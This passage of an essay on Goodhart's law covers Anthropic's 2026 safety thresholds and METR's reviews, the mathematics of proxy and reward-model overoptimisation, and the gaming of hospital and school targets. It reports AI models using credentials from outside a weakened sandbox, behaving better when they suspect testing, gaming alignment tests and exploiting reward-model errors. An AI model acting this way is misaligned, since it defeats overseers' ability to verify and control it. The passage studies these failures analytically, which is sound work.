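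That month Anthropic also rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its thresholds. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new version as a plan built on flexibility and "strong argument", which the company can change at any time. The policy does give the chief executive, the board and others a veto over large advances in capability. Nathan Calvin complained that it abandons earlier commitments to slow down or stop if the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the change was necessary for flexibility. The saturated tests partly support him, because a fixed score would have been a poor guide once every new model could reach it. But if a company may revise both the test and the threshold, outsiders find it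 hard to tell whether a model has passed or the company has changed the requirement.

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Before the release, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached the company's second biology threshold, which concerns help with novel biological or chemical weapons, and it decided that the model had not.

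Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the evidence from the company's system card, where a developer describes its tests of a model. Participants used the model in two research exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths.

- Thirteen of 16 participants in the first exercise and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
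- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.
- No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

The first two findings suggest that the model helps considerably, and the last two suggest that its help does not yet produce much that would work. Anthropic had to weigh these findings against each other without a formula. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that the company has not made clear what higher number would have changed it. Without such a number, nobody outside the company can check in advance how close the next model is to the threshold. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

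### An outside opinion on "low" risk

Anthropic also rates the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions, a problem researchers call misalignment. The Japanese technology site ITmedia reports that the company raised this rating from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in its August risk report, which covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) suggests that the report supports the rating with a chain of eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company would probably contain most of the harm from misbehaviour.

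In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement may therefore not extend to the next model if it is more capable.

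The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks before publication.

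In November Anthropic again rated this risk as low, this time for Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a relevant test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, less than a twelfth as often. The risk rating stayed the same, which is not necessarily a mistake, because it depends on much else and the new model also suspected more often that it was being tested. Still, this shows how little weight any single score may have in the final rating.

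Even a numerical threshold can cause disagreement. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Four days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, having concluded that it did not cross the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz objected, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had probably already passed a threshold worded as "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's policy has defined that phrase as two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024,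 within a single year. METR's estimate is also about a factor of two, but it does not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because it compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 instead, and Mowshowitz gives its range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can build safety standards on judgements that outsiders cannot examine. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may have learned in training to game them. On this view, a Chinese-style pass mark for such risks would be premature, because the score would have no established relation to the danger. The evidence behind the judgements is also hard to obtain. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the study of research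 speed, but Mother Jones reports in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that the company redacted the most important evidence from the published version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research.

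## How optimising a proxy breaks its link with the goal

Cotra worries that a model may learn to game its alignment tests. This is one of several ways that optimising a score can weaken its link with safety. The damage depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is the strength of the selection, training or effort that people direct at raising the score, and partly on why the score and the goal differ. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

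### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Regressional failure comes from noise. A safety score depends partly on luck, such as which questions the tester drew and how the judge graded borderline replies. A buyer who picks the highest-scoring of many models probably gets one that is both safer and luckier than average, so its score tends to overstate its safety. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric.

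Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. Suppose a chatbot's value to the public is s − 0.1s², where s is how strict it is. Among existing chatbots, s runs from 0 to 2, value rises from 0 to 1.6, and a straight line fits well. A developer who extends that line to s = 10 expects a value of 8, but the true value is zero because the chatbot now refuses nearly every request. In this example, the same curve applies throughout, but the developer has seen too little of it. In other cases the relationship changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal failure as harder to foresee than regressional failure, because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

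Causal failure happens when someone acts on a correlation that doesn't have the right cause behind it. Suppose chatbots that attach warnings to their replies also give less dangerous help, because careful training produces both. A developer who adds a warning to every reply by rule raises any score that counts warnings without making the chatbot safer. If every developer trains more carefully, all the chatbots become safer, but warnings no longer help a buyer tell which are safest. The British money figures of the 1970s are another example, because the Bank of England's own reform broke their link with spending.

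Adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. For example, a regulator might set a pass mark and a developer might train its model on the test questions, much as the Texarkana contractors taught the answers. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect when the regulator's own reward creates the motive. The name comes from a bounty in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed cobras and kill them for the money. A model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test could also cause adversarial failure, without any human cheating.

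The categories overlap, and not everyone finds them useful. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" covers too much and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, because Goodhart described a relationship that collapsed under pressure, while the noise behind regressional failure exists before anyone applies pressure. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), who surveyed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap*, warn against diagnosing a failure from its symptoms. If a chatbot that came first on a test does worse on new questions, it may have been lucky or its developer may have trained it specifically for that test, and the drop alone isn't enough to tell which.

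### The luck of the winner

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let a model's score be

M = G + e

where G is its true safety and e is the error. Suppose G and e are independent and normal, each with a mean of zero. The expected safety of a model with a given score follows in three steps:

1. Choose a number k so that G − kM has no correlation with M. This requires Cov(G, M) = k × Var(M). Because the error is independent of G, Cov(G, M) is just Var(G), so k = Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(e)).
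2. G − kM and M are jointly normal, so having no correlation makes them independent. Whatever the score, G − kM therefore still averages zero.
3. It follows that E[G | M] = kM.

If safety and error both have a variance of 1, k is one half, and half of any lead over the average is luck. The table shows what happens when a buyer picks the highest-scoring model from a pool of such models.

| Models tested | Average score of the winner | Average true safety of the winner |
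|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The winner's score always overstates its safety by a factor of two, but testing more models still finds a safer one. With 100 candidates, a buyer who could see each model's true safety would get one at 2.51, so choosing by the noisy score achieves about 70% of the possible gain.

The score's correlation with safety is 0.71 across all models but only about 0.30 among the top-scoring 1%. Strathern's sentence is therefore half right here, because the score ranks these top models poorly but choosing by it has still made the buyer safer.

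*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional failure is the easiest kind to correct, because Bayesian statistics can adjust for it by multiplying each score by its own k. If all the scores are equally noisy, this corrects the forecasts but leaves the ranking unchanged. If some scores are noisier than others, it can also change the ranking. A model that scores 3.0 on a short test with an error variance of 3 has an expected safety of 0.75, while one that scores 2.0 on a longer test with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected safety of 1.6, so the buyer should take the second model.

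### When errors are rare but enormous

The reassuring result above depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. A model that scores 10 most likely has a safety of about 5 and an error of about 5, because either one reaching 10 alone is far less likely.

Now suppose the error is never below 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. Its variance is 0.75, slightly smaller than before. But the error now exceeds 10 once in a thousand tests, while safety and error both exceed 5 about twice in a billion. Nearly all very high scores therefore come from a large error alone.

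| Score | Expected safety, normal error | Expected safety, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

Average safety in the pool is zero, so a buyer who insists on a score of 100 gets almost nothing for being so selective.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. A variable X is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x rises, for every positive t. Suppose the error is independent of the goal, sufficiently heavier-tailed than the goal, and slightly more regular than this definition requires. Then, as the required score rises, the expected goal returns to the average it would have without selection. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit,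 the expected goal rises without limit.

They also studied training, where developers have a standard precaution. A developer often trains a language model to please a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. To limit the harm from the reward model's mistakes, the developer penalises the language model for straying from its original behaviour. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

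KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

where P(x) is the trained model's probability of giving answer x and Q(x) is the original model's.

This precaution fails when the error has heavy tails. With the error in the table, one answer in 10¹⁸ has an undeserved reward of more than a million. If the language model learns to give such answers once in 10,000 times, its average reward rises by at least 100 and no longer indicates how good its answers are. The penalty for this change is tiny because the KL divergence is only about 0.003, whereas generating two answers and keeping the better one gives a divergence of about 0.19.

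Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in real reward models. For one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, the rewards of 16,000 ordinary generated answers looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards and found one that was extremely improbable. Giving it in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of about 13. This is reassuring about that reward model, though no search can cover every possible string.

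Even when errors have thin tails, selecting for higher scores can stop improving safety if the error depends on how safe a model is. Kwa and colleagues imagine a score that is exact for models more than one standard deviation from average safety and has a normal error, with a standard deviation of 2, for the rest. The error averages zero at every level of safety. Yet nearly all the highest scores go to models from the middle group, because only their scores can be inflated by error. The paper says the expected safety of the top scorers approaches the average as scores rise. It should approach one standard deviation above average, because the safest models in the middle group need the smallest errors to reach a high score. The conclusion still holds, because further selection stops improving safety.

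Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) take up this dependence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They define four outcomes as the required score rises:

- No Goodhart effect: the score stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
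- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

Picking the best of many normal scores is benign. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that it remains so when goal and error are correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the expected goal above a high threshold m is about

m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

The numerator is the covariance of safety and the score. So if the two are jointly normal and positively correlated, stricter selection on the score always raises expected safety. When the correlation is positive, stricter selection can lower expected safety only if the two are not jointly normal.

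Their example of the strong outcome uses an error that is largest where the goal is lowest. The goal averages 1 and cannot fall below 0. For one version of the error, the expected goal when the proxy exceeds a threshold m is about 1/m², or 0.01 at a threshold of 10. Giving the error a thinner tail lowers this to about 1/m³, because a large error is then even stronger evidence of a low goal. Rules of thumb that consider only the tails can therefore mislead.

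A high correlation in past data is weak protection too. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analysed a goal with a fixed maximum and an independent error whose tail follows a power law, like the 1/x³ above. They warn that at a correlation of 0.9, selecting much less than the top half can already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. With normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.99, the score would stay informative until selection reached roughly one candidate in 50 billion.

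They also simulated choosing among 100,000 recommendation algorithms with a test that underestimated how easily users become addicted to what they are shown. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with real user satisfaction, but the algorithm with the highest score had a satisfaction of only 986, when the best available was 56,539. This is a toy model, but it shows that choosing the top scorer can lead to a poor result even when the test correlates strongly with the goal.

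### The reward-model curves

The best-known measurements of this effect date from 2022, when the leading language models were far weaker than today's. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), then at OpenAI, studied how real quality changes as a model trains against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for the proxy and tracked the gold score.

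They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, which gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to earn more reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly it is lost. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25, when the answer with the highest proxy score is picked from about 1,400. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

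Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then successfully tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but lost its gains at about the same KL divergence. A KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

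If independent normal noise were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, so the fall in the curve must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal failure. For instance, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length when the extra text no longer helps. Kwa and colleagues found thin tails, and similarly suspect that the errors depend on quality. Neither paper isolates the cause. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what human judges choose and what they really want, because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth.

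*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, but a parabola in d fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline.

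The amount of preference data had remained the least understood part. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove, for a simplified setting with normally distributed rewards, that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pC)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, C is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the gain. A developer with few comparisons gets nothing from a larger K, and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

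They tested the effect of the number of comparisons, C, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose in a nearly straight line with √(ln C), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. This growth is slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln C) by only 40%. The formula predicts the best achievable gold score but does not explain why the score falls when a developer optimises the proxy too far.

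### Effort moves to what the metric records

These models treat the error as a property of the score, but people working for a reward also choose what to work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) put this choice at the centre of *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, in which they asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure output. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression, which the tests did not cover.

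In the model, an employer pays a worker a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured results. With one measure, the employer and worker together want to maximise

value of the work − cost of the effort − ½rb²σ²

where b is the bonus rate, r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measure. The last term is the cost of making someone's income depend on luck. With a single task, the employer only has to balance effort against this risk. With several tasks, the bonus also determines how the worker divides the effort.

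Suppose a safety team will work ten days a month without a bonus and will split them as its manager asks between passing a benchmark and looking for dangers the benchmark misses. The value of its work is the number of days spent on one task multiplied by the number spent on the other, so an even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. The manager then offers a bonus for the benchmark result. If a day's work is equally tiring on either task, the team now spends every day on the benchmark. Even if the team works 14 days because of the bonus, the value is 14 × 0 = 0. In this example, a fixed wage is better than any such bonus, however accurately the benchmark measures what it covers.

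This result holds only if the tasks compete for the same time or attention. The bonus would not cause this harm if the team could search for new dangers just as easily after a long day on the benchmark. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should weaken the incentive for one task when the competing tasks are hard to measure. Alternatively, the employer can divide the tasks between people, paying strong bonuses to those whose work is easy to measure and a fixed wage to the others.

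Another remedy is to choose people who care about the neglected task. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) show in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* that investors may do best to appoint a manager who cares more than they do about the goal that is harder to measure. They can then reward the easier-to-measure goal more strongly without the manager abandoning the other.

### Distortion as an angle

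*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its risk and its distortion. Distortion is how badly the measure directs effort, and it can be pictured as the angle between two arrows. The arrow f shows how much each possible action raises the goal, and g shows how much each action raises the metric. If the arrows point the same way, whatever raises the metric also raises the goal in the same proportion.

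A simple version of the model shows the loss caused by the angle. Ignoring noise for now, suppose the worker puts effort aᵢ into each action i, at a total cost of ½Σaᵢ², and receives b for each point on the metric.

1. The worker does best by setting each aᵢ to b × gᵢ, so effort follows the metric's arrow.
2. The goal then rises by b(f · g), where f · g is the sum of the products fᵢgᵢ, and the effort costs ½b²|g|².
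3. The best bonus rate is b = (f · g) ÷ |g|².
4. The net gain at that rate is ½|f|²cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the arrows. A perfect metric would give ½|f|².

The share of the possible gain that survives is therefore cos²θ: 75% at 30 degrees, 50% at 45 degrees and nothing at 90.

Suppose a developer's staff can train a chatbot to recognise danger or drill it on test questions. Each unit of effort on training adds 1 to both safety and the score, while each unit on drilling adds 3 to the score and nothing to safety. The angle between safety and the score is then about 72 degrees, and even the best bonus rate, 0.1, achieves only 10% of the possible gain. If management sets the rate at 1, the staff put three times as much effort into drilling as into training, and put in effort worth 5 to produce safety worth 1. If drilling also reduced safety by 1 per unit, the angle would exceed 90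 degrees and any bonus would make the chatbot less safe.

Noise lowers the best bonus rate further, to (f · g) ÷ (|g|² + rσ²). This is a separate problem from the angle between f and g, because using more test questions reduces σ² without changing the angle. The angle can't be inferred from past correlation either, since a score and real-world safety may have moved together for reasons unrelated to the actions a bonus encourages.

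Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) find in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* that more distortion in a performance measure can justify a stronger bonus rather than a weaker one when workers also think about their careers, or expect a good result to bring a tougher target next year. Those concerns already influence workers' effort, so employers have to take them into account when setting the bonus.

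### Mild, severe or absent

The assumptions that separate harmless targets from damaging ones are fairly specific.

| Assumption | What more pressure does to the goal |
|---|---|
| Every action raises the metric and the goal in the same proportion | Raises it, with no distortion |
| Score and goal are jointly normal and positively correlated | Raises it, though the score may overstate the gain |
| The error is independent and has a much heavier tail than the goal | Raises it at first, then returns it to its average |
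| The largest errors occur where the goal is lowest | Can drive it to its minimum |
| Unmeasured but necessary work competes for the same effort | Can lower it even when the reward is small |
| The metric rewards mainly actions that harm the goal | Lowers it from the start |

Noah Smith's example of hand-washing comes close to the first row.

A safety score does not fit neatly into any one row. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so luck can raise it only so far, but the harm a model does has no such limit. If a model passes 98% of its tests and then helps someone cause a disaster, its score differs enormously from its true safety because its true safety is so low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly argue that the dangerous tail may be in the goal rather than the measure. Selecting by score favours such models if the qualities that earn passes also make disasters more likely, which cannot be determined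 from the score.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that no developer can fully specify what it wants or train a model to do exactly that, that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They therefore call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Some error between proxy and goal is easy to grant, but its consequences depend on its tail and its relation to the goal, and an unknown error is not necessarily of the worst kind. Their claim about the breaking point is better supported. Gao and colleagues could predict where the gold score would peak only because they had a gold model. A developer who has only the proxy sees its score keep rising both before and after the gold score peaks.

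## What happened when public services and manufacturers were given targets

Researchers who study targets in hospitals, schools and factories need a second measure of the goal that carried no reward, because they have no gold model to supply the true result. Examples are deaths after treatment, scores on another test and exhaust emissions measured on the road. These measures show that some targets achieved much of what the people who set them wanted, while others mostly improved the targeted figures.

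### Stars for English hospitals

In 2001 the government began publishing a yearly rating, from zero to three stars, for each National Health Service (NHS) trust in England. Trusts are organisations that run hospitals, ambulances or other NHS services. The rating combined about 50 targets, and several of the most important were for waiting times. Managers of trusts that did badly risked public embarrassment and dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compared the system to a watered-down version of Soviet production targets.

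Reported results improved sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission to hospital. The figures were 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. Ambulance services had been told since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only about 40% in 1999–2000. Once the target counted towards the stars, even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

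Some of the ambulance figures were false. In some services, the number of responses jumped at eight minutes and dropped sharply just after, whereas unaltered records should show a fairly smooth fall from one minute to the next. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute limit. A service that reaches 70% of calls in time and another 8% during the ninth minute can report 75% by rewriting only five records in every hundred. Services also decided which calls to class as life-threatening, and the proportion ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

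Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident they could deal with them within four hours. Others cancelled operations or brought in extra staff while officials were measuring waiting times. In the worst case Bevan and Hood describe, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients without falsifying any figures. It did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this diversion of effort.

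Nobody audited the data systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the overall improvement was real. In the investigations they cite, between 7% and 33% of the organisations had gamed their figures. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan (2009) answered no and argued that targets had brought real improvements in care, although his paper with Hood is often used as a case against them.

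### What happened to the patients

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined whether the four-hour target led hospitals to put less effort into work that nobody measured or to report figures that looked better than the reality. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts in England, they found that waiting times fell substantially between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of either effect.

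In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) asked whether the four-hour deadline affected how many patients died. They had no control group, because the target applied to every English emergency department, and no baseline, because there were no systematic records of waiting times from before it. They relied instead on the cluster of departures just before four hours. The King's Fund cites a 2009 analysis which found that 66% of patients admitted to a ward left the emergency department in the last ten minutes before the deadline, compared with 21% of all patients.

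With records of 24.7 million visits from April 2011 to March 2013, the researchers proceeded in four steps:

1. They counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval after arrival.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts below 180 minutes and above 400, where they assumed that the target made no difference, and used it to fill in the gap between.
3. The surplus of real departures over the curve just before 240 minutes, matched by a shortage just after, gave the number of patients whom the deadline had moved forward.
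4. They estimated how many patients in this new mix would have died, or gone to a ward, without the target, and compared that with what happened.

For patients who waited between 180 and 400 minutes, the target cut the average wait by 21 minutes. Those whose waits it brought under the deadline left 59 minutes sooner. The share of affected patients who died within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a reduction of 14%. The share admitted to wards rose by 4.6 percentage points, but nights in hospital and procedures did not increase significantly. Doctors seem to have made many of the extra admissions to meet the deadline. These admissions raised the government's costs by about 5%, which works out at roughly $43,000 for each year of life saved if the benefit lasted only one year.

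The target therefore distorted medical decisions and probably also saved lives. To find out whether shorter waits or extra admissions had saved them, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. Deaths fell most for the serious diagnoses in which the deadline cut waits the most. The reduction did not vary with how full the wards were, although fuller wards took fewer of the extra admissions. This suggests that faster treatment saved the lives. Later data are consistent with that. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk* reports a study of more than five million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 people admitted six to eight hours after arrival.

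The 14% estimate depends on the curve and on which patients were moved ahead of the deadline. If doctors had hurried healthier patients through, the target would seem to have prevented deaths that were never going to happen. But the patients who moved were about as old as expected and had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate too low, if anything. The comparison also holds constant the staff and computer systems that hospitals acquired because of the target, so it measures the effect of the deadline alone, not the whole policy.

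For planned operations there was a control group, since Scotland did not adopt the English regime. From 2001 to 2005 the English government lowered the maximum wait from 18 months to six, in steps that it had announced in advance. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, calculated

effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

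and found that the targets reduced the average wait by 13 days. For the patient at the 90th percentile, who waits longer than nine out of ten others, the reduction was 55 days.

The coefficients in the paper imply that the average wait in England fell by only four or five days between the two periods, while the Scottish average rose by about eight. Nearly two-thirds of the estimated effect therefore comes from the rise in Scotland, and it counts as an effect only if English waits would otherwise have risen similarly. This is plausible because waits in the two countries had followed similar trends before the policy, and Wales and Northern Ireland later followed a path like Scotland's. Individual English hospitals also responded to pressure from the target. When the share of a hospital's waiting list that was about to breach the target rose by one percentage point, the hospital admitted nearly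 1% more patients in the next quarter.

The same pressure led hospitals to suspend about 2% more patients from their lists and remove about 2.7% more, and neither group counted towards the target. Propper and colleagues found little harm. Emergency admissions and lengths of stay did not change relative to Scotland, and deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points, from around 1.7%. Within England, though, death rates were no different at hospitals under more pressure, so something other than the targets may explain the fall. These death rates also exclude any patient whom a hospital removed from its list and never treated.

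### Why studies of one health service disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as failure, and both sides can be right. Bevan and Hood collected cases of altered records and neglected patients, which undoubtedly occurred. The economists asked whether patients did worse on average. *Lessons from the 4-hour standard in England for Australia* contrasts the finding by Kelman and Friedman with a review of the Mid Staffordshire trust that attributed a significant rise in deaths there to an excessive focus on time targets. If deaths rose by 15% at one of 155 trusts of equal size, the national total would rise by 0.1%, too little for a study of averages to detect. Death rates would also not count the 25 people who lost their sight.

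The studies also cover different targets. Ambulance crews or their managers recorded arrival times, which hardly anyone else could check. It is harder to fake a patient's departure from an emergency department, because the patient has either gone home or moved to a ward or another hospital that has a record of receiving them. Gruber and colleagues checked for invented times by looking at the last digit of each recorded wait, since real waits should end in every digit about equally often. They concluded that staff had probably miscoded less than 1% of waits.

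That check covers 2011 to 2013, and the earlier figures may have been less accurate. For 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Patients can misjudge time, particularly when they are ill, so the survey does not prove that 19% of the records were false. Both sources still show improvement, with the survey figure up from 69% two years earlier.

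Kelman and Friedman found no distortion between 2003 and 2006, while Gruber and colleagues found many unnecessary admissions some years later. By 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average patient. Staff had also had years to learn what would count as meeting the target. It is unclear whether the fines, this practice or simply a more sensitive method explains the difference.

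Readmissions matter as well as deaths. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* summarises a study of 161 trusts in which shorter average waits were associated with higher readmission rates. Hospitals may have been sending people home too early, but the association could have other causes. On balance, the evidence suggests that hospital waiting targets did more good than harm. The evidence on ambulance targets is much weaker, because nobody seems to have compared the reported times with what happened to patients.

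### A test for distortion, from American job training

Most of these studies looked for particular tricks, so they could miss any that the researchers hadn't thought of. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, instead tested for distortion by comparing how closely a measure tracked the true goal before and after it was rewarded. If the association weakens, people have probably found ways to raise the measure without advancing the goal, even if no one knows what those ways are.

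Courty and Marschke applied this to a large public training programme created by the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, which was meant to raise the earnings of poor and unemployed Americans. Local agencies received extra money for meeting standards such as the share of trainees who had a job on the day they formally left the programme. Agencies had some choice over that date. They could sign off a trainee who had just found work and keep a jobless one enrolled for up to 90 days in case they found work, though neither choice taught the trainee anything. Courty and Marschke found the weakening they had predicted.

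The formula for noisy scores in the previous section shows why the test works. Each extra point on the measure raises the expected goal by k, the goal's share of the total variance, which is 0.5 if goal and error both have a variance of 1. If agencies then game the measure by widely varying amounts, and this adds 2 to the variance of the error, k falls to 0.25 and each extra point predicts half as much real benefit as before.

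The same formula shows two weaknesses in the test. If all agencies gamed to the same extent, every score would rise equally and k would stay at 0.5, so the test would not detect the gaming. If the rewards led the worst agencies to catch up with the best, the variance of the goal might fall from 1 to 0.5, which would lower k to 0.33 without any gaming. A weaker association shows that the measure has become less informative about differences between agencies, but it does not by itself show that trainees were worse off.

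### Two tests of the same pupils

Schools offer a more direct comparison, because pupils sometimes sit two tests of the same subject and only one affects the school. In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a state test, gave cash to schools whose scores rose enough, and threatened to intervene in those whose scores fell. Samples of Kentucky pupils also sat the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey that carried no consequences for schools. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the results of the two tests in a 1998 report for the research organisation RAND.

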